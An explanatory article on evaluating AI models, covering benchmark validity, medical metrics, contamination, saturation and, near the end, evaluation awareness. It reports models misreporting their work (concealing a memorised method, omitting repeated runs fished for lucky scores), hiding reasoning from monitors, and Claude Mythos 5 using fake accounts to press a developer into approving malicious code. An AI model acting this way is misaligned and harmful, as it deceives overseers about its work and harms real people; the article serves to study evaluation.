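# Assessing AI models: why evaluation is hard, and which reviews could begin accountability in healthcare

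## What an evaluation of an AI model measures

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) model means observing how it behaves and deciding what those observations justify believing or doing. Developers evaluate models to find out whether a new version improves on the old one. Buyers, regulators and hospitals read the results when deciding what to use or permit. The evidence includes scores on fixed sets of questions, experiments with users, clinical trials, hospital records and inspections of an institution's procedures. These sources often disagree, sometimes about a single product, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what was observed.

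### Model, system and use

A model is a trained program that takes in text, an image or a row of laboratory values and produces an answer or a probability. People usually use a model as part of a system, which also includes the instructions its maker places ahead of every conversation, the tools it can call on (such as a web search or a patient's records), the screen it appears on and the people who work around it. One system can also have several uses. A nurse between patients and a frightened parent at midnight may consult the same chatbot. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating deployed AI, therefore treats a deployment decision as "a decision about a system, not about a model."

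Researchers mostly test models through an application programming interface (API), which connects their own software directly to the model. The public mostly uses a web page or an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions from nine tests to seven versions of the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, once through the API and once through the web page, with memory and personalisation switched off. Scores through the API were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The systems also ranked differently, with a correlation of only 0.52 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the web page (90.8% to 93.9%). When the researchers added publicly circulated copies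 of the makers' hidden instructions to their API requests, the gap in accuracy barely changed. They could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, so part of the gap may be a difference between models, but in either case the API score can mislead someone choosing a chatbot.

How much a model's answers differ between the API and ChatGPT depends on what is measured. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put each of 50 questions that patients had posted to an online medical service three times to the same version of OpenAI's GPT by different routes. With GPT-5.3, 54% of the answers through the API asked the user for more information, compared with 76% in ChatGPT and 91% in ChatGPT Health, the product's dedicated health mode. With GPT-5.4, the API figure was higher, at 77% against 52% in ChatGPT. The clinical content (which diagnoses, tests and referrals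 an answer mentioned, and what level of care it named) varied much less. A researcher could therefore probably use the API to study which illnesses a model brings up, but not whether it asks a follow-up question. These were easy conditions, with no earlier conversation and no connected medical records.

An evaluator also cannot correct for the system around a model by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. In a test reported in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same supporting structure raised one model's score to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged. Tools can also change what a test measures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal by Google researchers for testing general intelligence, gives the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the score reflects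 its searching. A psychologist would consider that test invalid as a measure of memory, but a hospital that plans to provide the search tool anyway might find it more useful than a test without search.

### From a phenomenon to a claim

The most common way to evaluate an AI model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) review 445 benchmarks and break the reasoning behind a benchmark into four parts: a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is reasoning over several steps, the task is to answer word problems, the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one, and the claim is whatever someone concludes from the results.

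Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot gives safe medical advice. The phenomenon is safe medical advice. For the task, the company writes 200 patient cases, known as vignettes, and asks the chatbot whether each patient should go home, to a family doctor or to an emergency department. A panel of doctors agrees on the right answers, and the chatbot matches them in 180 cases. The metric is the share of correct answers, which is 90%. The company then announces that its chatbot is ready for patients.

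"Safe" has no settled meaning, so an evaluation can go wrong before anyone writes a test case. It might mean never telling a person having a heart attack to wait. It might also cover dangerous doses, or the harm of sending many healthy people to emergency departments. The company has to choose a definition, and the score won't reflect whatever that definition leaves out.

Whoever writes a patient vignette has already done much of a doctor's work by picking out the symptoms that matter, putting them in order and leaving out the rest. Real patients may ramble or forget to mention chest pain, so a chatbot that handles vignettes well may still handle patients badly. The psychologist Samuel Messick called this kind of fault in a test construct under-representation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarizes the term as meaning that a test leaves out part of the attribute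 it is supposed to measure.

The metric, the share of correct answers, counts every mistake equally. Two chatbots could each get 20 of the 200 cases wrong, one by sending 20 people with colds to an emergency department and the other by telling 20 people with heart attacks to stay at home. Both would score 90%. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon being measured, a problem Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a list of possible answers can raise scores because it contains the right one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can also raise scores by giving graders fluent or wordy answers.

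*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which an evaluator can observe directly, from a construct, which is abstract and needs indirect evidence. The claim "The chatbot agrees with our doctors on 90% of written cases like these" concerns a criterion, and the company's test supports it. The company's announcement, "Ready for patients", concerns a construct. It also covers a whole system in use, while the company tested only answers to text. The paper gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result is fair evidence that the model can also do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because the second conclusion goes much further beyond what was measured. A test too narrow to support a broad claim may therefore still support a modest one. Stanford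 HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers based on the same work, reduces the matter to asking what the claim is, what the testers tested, and whether the two match.

### Forms of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea into psychology in 1955, for attributes such as depression that, unlike temperature, no instrument can measure directly. Messick later argued that the other kinds of validity are all evidence for construct validity. In his view, validity depends on how a score is interpreted and used, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Some theorists reject this view, as Salaudeen and colleagues note, but the main professional bodies in educational and psychological testing accept it. It suits AI because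 people use a single published score for many purposes.

A test has content validity if its items represent the whole of its subject. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. In 1982, a researcher compared the questionnaire with the nine official criteria for depression and found that it covered six well and two in part, but had nothing on agitation. The company's 200 vignettes would have the same defect if none concerned a child or a pregnant woman.

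Ecological validity is how well performance on a test predicts behaviour in real settings. Wang and colleagues divide it into the input, the model's task and the context of the exchange. A benchmark can use real patients' questions and still fall short on context, which Wang and colleagues isolate by comparing the API with the web page.

Predictive validity is narrower and easier to check, since it concerns only whether the score forecasts some later or external result. Alaa and colleagues checked it for MedQA, a benchmark of questions from the American medical licensing examination. For each question, they found ten doctors' notes in the records of a large academic hospital in which the plan for the patient involved the same drug or diagnosis. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 71% of the examination questions correctly and 28% of the real cases. Among only the cases that matched questions it had answered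 correctly, it got 29% right, so knowing that it had answered a question correctly barely helped predict whether it would get the corresponding patient right. Meta's Llama 3 did worse than GPT-4 on the examination, at 54%, but better on the real cases, at 48%. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and two cases that share a drug may not be much alike. Both models are also long out of date, but a hospital could repeat the method on its own records with any current model.

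### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Much medical AI produces a probability rather than advice in words. It estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease, and raises an alert when that probability passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true cases, and is the measure that doctors and nurses notice in their daily work.

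Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Take a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 patients of whom 20 are ill. The test flags 80% of the 20, which makes 16 true alerts. It also flags 10% of the 980 who are well, which makes 98 false ones. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are correct. If 200 of the 1,000 are ill, the same test does far better:

| | 20 of 1,000 ill | 200 of 1,000 ill |
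|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 160 |
| False alerts | 98 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 40 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 67% |

In general, if *p* is the proportion of patients who are ill, positive predictive value equals sensitivity × *p*, divided by the sum of sensitivity × *p* and (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). Accuracy alone doesn't show how many ill patients a test finds or how many of its alerts are correct. With 20 of the 1,000 patients ill, the test classifies 898 correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would classify 980 correctly and miss every ill patient.

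The same is true of products on the market. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes a detector, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that finds unexpected blood clots in the lungs. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity 95%, but in a centre where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of its alerts are false.

Sensitivity and specificity also change from one group of patients to another. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* presents a detector of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, that found 58.3% of cases in one collection of heart recordings and 99.2% in another. A sensitivity figure therefore describes a model's performance on particular patients. This is the reason for external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places whose data were not used to build it.

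Another measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not need a threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC in 894 women was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the women. But a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear to have a risk below 1%, and surgeons who trusted that number would give her the wrong operation. The AUC also does not determine where to set the threshold, which is a medical judgement. Specialists often recommend a threshold of 10% for this model, which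 means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no value of the AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

### Kinds of evidence, and accountability

Benchmarks compare models quickly and under fixed conditions. Tests of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, record what a model does when it has tools and some freedom to act. The results are harder to interpret when the model recognises that it is being tested. Medical examination questions and vignettes test clinical knowledge without real patients. In user experiments, researchers score the decisions people make after consulting the AI. Studies in working clinics, including randomised trials, compare care with and without the AI. Hospital records show how a system already in use has performed on the patients who happened to come. Developers and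 hospitals also review their own systems, for instance in silent trials, which run a model on live patient data but hide its outputs from those giving care. Regulators, accreditors and independent auditors examine systems and their records from outside.

Any of these can produce a finding without obliging anyone to respond. Accountability requires a named party to explain a system's effects to someone who can impose consequences. This definition follows the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* lists his elements of accountability as an actor, a forum, a relationship between them, an account and consequences. For example, a hospital (the actor) might have to explain to a regulator (the forum) why its alarm missed a group of patients, and the regulator could order the hospital to switch the alarm off.

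Accountability differs from accuracy and transparency. An alarm can be right nearly every time while nobody has to explain its errors, and a company can publish all its test results without owing anyone an answer about them. Legal liability, meaning responsibility under the law with legal sanctions, is closer, and *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* treats it as one part of accountability. A hospital's board, for example, can demand an explanation from its managers, and dismiss them, even when no one has broken a law. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a literature review, found writers using "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably, though the review itself reserves the possibility of sanction for liability. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, meaning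 a gap in who has which duty and whether anyone carries it out, rather than an absence of law. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* proposes that hospitals close this gap before a system goes live, with a document that names who answers for the model, for local testing and for monitoring, and who has the authority to suspend the model's use.

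## Benchmark tests and the limits of their scores

Benchmarks have shaped AI research for almost forty years. In 1987 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds American military research, held its first speech-to-text benchmark, and the best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), that result was one cause of a 25-year slump in interest and funding. The slump ended in 2012, when a neural network easily beat its rivals at classifying pictures in the ImageNet benchmark. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whom the magazine interviewed, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they are broken but can be fixed.

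The basic procedure has hardly changed. Researchers collect tasks with known answers, keep them out of the training data, give every model the same tasks and publish the share each gets right. Errors can enter at any step, and a test that worked well at first can later stop working.

### Building the test

A designer starts by defining the ability, or phenomenon, that the test should measure. The scheme of phenomenon, task, metric and claim comes from Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, in which 29 experts recorded how designers handled each part. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is one such term, so two tests of it can rank the same models differently without either containing a mistake.

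Next, the designer collects tasks. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many designers relied on readily available material: 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human examinations and other existing sources, as many medical benchmarks do. Bean and colleagues cite the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

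These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The papers come from six leading conferences and were published no later than 2024, so benchmark design may have improved since.

The designer then needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, researchers took problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and writes its own repair. Automatic tests, which the model can't see, then check the result. The projects' programmers wrote these tests to check their own repairs. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and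 the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one case, the tests called for a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another, a programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

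OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some faults raise scores, because tests that check too little let incomplete repairs pass. The best models had reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

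Benchmarks written by experts can also contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them.

### Running the test

To run a benchmark, a researcher adds instructions to each task, sets limits and decides which tools the model may use. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI lets the model write out its reasoning and run Python code, ends the attempt after a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and collects the answer as a short program.

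Small changes in wording can change a model's benchmark score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which scores shifted drastically when a question was paraphrased or the names in an arithmetic problem were changed. Since the names don't affect the arithmetic, part of the score must depend on the wording the designer happened to choose. Bean and colleagues suggest asking the same question in several ways.

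The software around the model, often called a harness, can affect scores much more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. These are the best results from each harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. When both used the "high" level, the gap was wider, with scores of 54.8% and 99.9%.

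Both scores are correct. The standard harness tests all models in the same way, while the second gives a score closer to what a customer with that software would get. A reader who sees only one score, without the name of the harness, could badly misjudge the model.

### Scoring the answers

Most benchmarks compare a model's answer with a stored one. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their questions. Exact matching is easy to run and consistent, but it doesn't assess how the model reached its answer. FrontierMath awards a point for the right final answer without checking a proof. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, models had solved three of its problems between them, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified, according to henry's 2026 article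 for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Essays, advice and conversations can't be marked against a single right answer. Experts can mark them, but this is slow and expensive, so benchmark designers often use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. Bean and colleagues found model graders in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed and human ratings in 13.0%.

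A grader's mistakes can distort a ranking. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. A model that is right 85% of the time would score about 84%, with 81 points from right answers and 3 from wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 80%. The five-point gap has shrunk to less than four, and adding more questions would not restore it. If the second model wrote so fluently that the grader accepted half of its wrong answers, it would score 86%, higher than the more accurate model.

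Language models have become much better at finding mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured the share of errors that models detect in research papers evaluating public policies. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found fewer than one error in three. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99%. That figure is a sensitivity, which doesn't count false alarms, so a checker that objected to every sentence would score 100%. Finding errors in a research paper is also a different task from marking answers on a benchmark.

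OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared AI and human judgement more directly. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. They disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the most common issue for 9.4% of the tasks and the agents for 4.1%. OpenAI concluded that the agents had found the same broad kinds of fault but undercounted them.

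### How large a lead has to be

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its designer could have written, so a score has sampling error, as an opinion poll does. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a score of 85% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 points either way.

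Suppose a second model scores 83%. If the two models had answered separate sets of 500 questions, the errors in both scores would contribute to the margin of error on the difference, which would be about 4.5 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be luck. Each model would have to answer about 2,600 questions to bring that margin down to 2 points.

Models usually answer the same questions, which permits a paired comparison. Many questions are easy enough for both models or too hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which is better. Only the questions on which one model succeeds and the other fails make a difference. If *b* is the number that only the first model gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right, the standard error of the lead is the square root of *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*, divided by *n*. In both columns below, the models score 85% and 83% on the same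 500 questions:

| | Models rarely disagree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first model is right | 15 | 45 |
| Only the second model is right | 5 | 35 |
| Lead of the first model | 2 points | 2 points |
| 95% margin on the lead | ±1.7 points | ±3.5 points |

The lead slightly exceeds the margin on the left but is well below it on the right. Calculating this requires more than the two totals. It requires the results for each question, which developers would have to publish.

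Researchers often skip even the simpler calculation. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The margin assumes that the designer drew the questions at random, but just 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. It also ignores faulty answer keys and lenient graders, so the true uncertainty is usually larger than the calculated margin.

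### Contamination

A benchmark's questions or answers may be in a model's training data, so a high score may come from memorization. This problem, called contamination, is hard to avoid because developers train models on vast amounts of public text, including the websites where researchers post benchmarks.

OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to elicit recall. All three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning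 shows it recalling roughly which software version had introduced that setting. Such recall proves that a model has seen the material, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score.

In other cases contamination changes what a test measures. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on whether a model can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The researchers gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and cut off their internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

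Newer models came out before Owen and Bye had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, achieved the highest score. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO" and derived its own method from a partial reconstruction of the paper's method, without acknowledging this. Owen and Bye attributed most of its score to memorisation. The task tested invention in the two older models but largely recall and engineering in Astra. The experiment therefore doesn't support the conclusion that AI is becoming more inventive, although a chart of the scores by release date would seem to show this. Even the models that knew the method failed to match the paper's result, which suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them.

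The boundary between remembering and reasoning is not sharp. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom follow the mathematician Terence Tao in treating contamination as a matter of degree. It ranges from a model repeating a solution from its training data to a model combining known results and techniques, as mathematicians do, in a way that may amount to legitimate research.

Models can also get access to the answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the stored histories of the software projects in the test.

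### Saturation

Researchers call a test saturated when scores come so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models. FrontierMath shows how quickly this can happen. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 because the leading models had become hard to tell apart on older mathematics tests. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems mostly from professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each contributor spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch suggested that some of these problems might remain unsolved for decades.

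The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. After corrections in June 2026 left 43 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Neither sampling error nor the removal of seven problems could explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, so the scores are strong evidence that models became far better at problems of this type. The gaps between the top scores are much weaker evidence that one leading model is better than another. Epoch scores models on the 41 problems it keeps private, so each is worth 2.4 points. Astra's score matches 40 problems solved and Fable 5's matches 37, which means the gap of more than seven points between them is a difference of three problems.

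Epoch has since built a harder test, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe. Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model scores a point by settling a problem within a $300 budget, using a proof that the program Lean can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, and four other models solved none. The test cannot rank those four, just as a saturated test could not. A model can be near the top of one mathematics benchmark and near the bottom of another, so a reader can learn very little about mathematical ability from a percentage alone.

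A model that scores near the maximum on difficult tests may still fall short in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of overall capability.

### The pressure to score well

High scores help companies sell their models, and companies know in advance which tests their customers will look at. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies of benchmark shortcomings and list misaligned incentives and gamed results among the systemic flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement opens with the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the higher of the two scores that ARC Prize headlined.

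Benchmark scores can misrepresent a model's ability even when nobody cheats. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score on a public test, it selects partly for ability, but also for luck and for traits that suit the quirks of that test. Manheim adds in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers often "teach to the test" by using substitute data that resemble a known evaluation. The model may then become specialised in questions like those on the test, even if the actual questions stay secret. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

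Selective reporting has a similar effect. Kearns cites research showing that it distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of chatbots. The models in Owen and Bye's experiment did much the same thing on a small scale. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's final report omitted its own.

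Developers can also have ties to the test itself. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. That access gives OpenAI an opportunity to train on the problems that its competitors lack, though it is not evidence that the company did so. According to henry, OpenAI also noticed more errors in FrontierMath than anyone had expected, and Epoch then began its audit. OpenAI published the two studies that discredited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro after the best scores on both had passed 80%.

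### Estimating ability from many tests

If single benchmarks are unreliable, a large collection of them might do better. Kearns tries to quantify construct validity from such a collection, using methods from psychology. Psychologists infer a personality trait from how people's answers to many questions rise and fall together.

Two groups had already tried something similar with language models. Social scientists used latent factor models, which treat every benchmark score as the result of a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. But larger models do better at almost everything, so the main ability this method finds often just reflects model size. Computer scientists used observational scaling laws, which compress many scores into a few numbers and use those to predict results on new tasks. These laws leave out measurement error, so they tend to fit the quirks of the particular benchmarks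 used.

Kearns combines the latent factor model and scaling laws in a "structured capabilities model". In it, a language model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores, with measurement error entering only at the last step. Kearns fitted all three approaches to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of benchmark scores. The combined model gave a simpler explanation of the data than the latent factor model and removed the dominant factor that tracked size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling laws did.

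Better prediction is good evidence that the estimated abilities extend beyond the quirks of any one test, but weaker evidence that names such as "reasoning" describe them accurately. Combining tests cancels out only errors that differ from test to test. If a developer trained a model on the answers to ten mathematics benchmarks, all ten scores would rise together, and the result would look like mathematical ability. The method also requires the size of each model, which the makers of leading commercial models seldom publish.

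### The case for imperfect tests

Manheim accepts most of these criticisms but still defends benchmarks, arguing that policymakers who ignore them will rely on something worse, either impressions or the industry's assurances. Sceptics have repeatedly said that AI would never manage some task and then been wrong, while enthusiasts predicted that superhuman general intelligence would have arrived by now. In Manheim's view, both groups overlook imperfect but useful evidence. The first measurement of something is also the most valuable, because it replaces a guess.

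Adamczewski and Bloom make a more specific and perhaps more persuasive argument. By the summer of 2026, AI developers and mathematicians had announced that AI had solved several open problems. Those announcements show that AI can solve such problems, but not how often it fails, how much the attempts cost or how much people helped. A benchmark sets the list of problems in advance and reports failures as well as successes. It also holds the budget constant and compares several models under the same conditions. Of the shortcomings Adamczewski and Bloom list, a benchmark leaves only contamination unresolved.

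This defence works best for comparisons under fixed conditions and for large differences, such as the rise on Tier 4. It works less well when someone treats a score as permission to use a system. A poor measurement can then do more harm than none, because a hospital that knows it has no evidence may be more careful than one with a reassuring score. Manheim partly concedes this by saying that bad evaluations are informative especially when readers understand what the evaluators tested.

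### Proposed repairs

One remedy for contamination is to keep the questions private. Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems and normally scores models on the rest. But this prevents outsiders from checking the answer key, which matters because two in five of the benchmark's problems needed attention. For public benchmarks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, distinctive text that lets developers find test material in their training data and remove it. Canary strings work only if developers are diligent about doing this, even though they benefit from high scores.

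Another approach is to write new questions for every round. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours in October 2026. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the anonymised solutions. The best system solved nine problems, and the only one built on a model with publicly downloadable weights solved none. The organisers also introduced negative marks, so a wrong proof scores lower than a blank. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, for example, a system should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

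This much care limits the number of questions. With only ten, a score of nine is compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 98%. Using new questions in each round also makes it harder to track progress. Two of the systems each solved two more problems than in the previous round, but the ten new problems may have been easier.

Reporting uncertainty takes much less work than either of these. A developer already has the results for each question and could publish them alongside the total score, with a margin of error and the number of runs. Anyone could then make the paired comparison, or recalculate the scores if an audit finds that some questions are broken. For private tests, a developer or evaluator could report which questions each model got right without revealing the questions themselves.

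Design checklists are meant to prevent earlier mistakes, made while a benchmark is being designed. Bean and colleagues offer eight recommendations with checklist items, such as stating which aspects of a phenomenon the test excludes, or checking whether a required answer format is itself difficult for models. Manheim points to BetterBench for technical benchmarks, a preliminary list from the research organisation RAND for general-purpose AI, and STREAM for tests of dangerous misuse. Only 53.4% of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity, so a checklist could prompt many designers to include it.

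A checklist cannot guarantee that a benchmark is reviewed well. OpenAI had three engineers examine every problem in SWE-bench Verified before release, and at least 82 flawed ones still got through. Engineers in the later audit had an advantage over the original reviewers because they could concentrate on the problems that a strong model kept failing. Audits after publication therefore have a separate role from reviews before release. Epoch AI has started to provide such audits through its Benchmark Reviews programme, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

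## Testing models that recognise tests and act on their own

Better benchmark questions don't help if a model behaves differently in tests than in use. Recent models often recognise, or at least suspect, that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This does little harm when a test measures arithmetic, since the model still has to do the sums. It matters much more when a test measures how a model tends to behave, such as whether it cheats or hides its mistakes, because a model that suspects a test could behave well until the test is over.

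cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates awareness from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. A perfectly invariant model could recognise every test, and its results would still be good evidence of how it behaves in use. An evaluator therefore has to find out both how often a model suspects a test and how much the suspicion changes what it does.

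### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did this with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model's reasoning included the possibility that it was being evaluated in 96% of cases.

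The 96% figure is the share of runs in one test in which the possibility of being tested came up. It doesn't show that the model decided it was in a test, or that it acted differently as a result. It may not even show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it is a kind of sensitivity and the matching specificity is missing. That would be the share of real conversations in which the possibility doesn't come up.

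Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less reasoning after being told about a monitor. If the 96% fell to 50% in a later model, that could be because the model was less suspicious or because it wrote down less of its reasoning.

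Another method is to ask the model directly, but its answers can differ greatly from its conduct. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less prominently.

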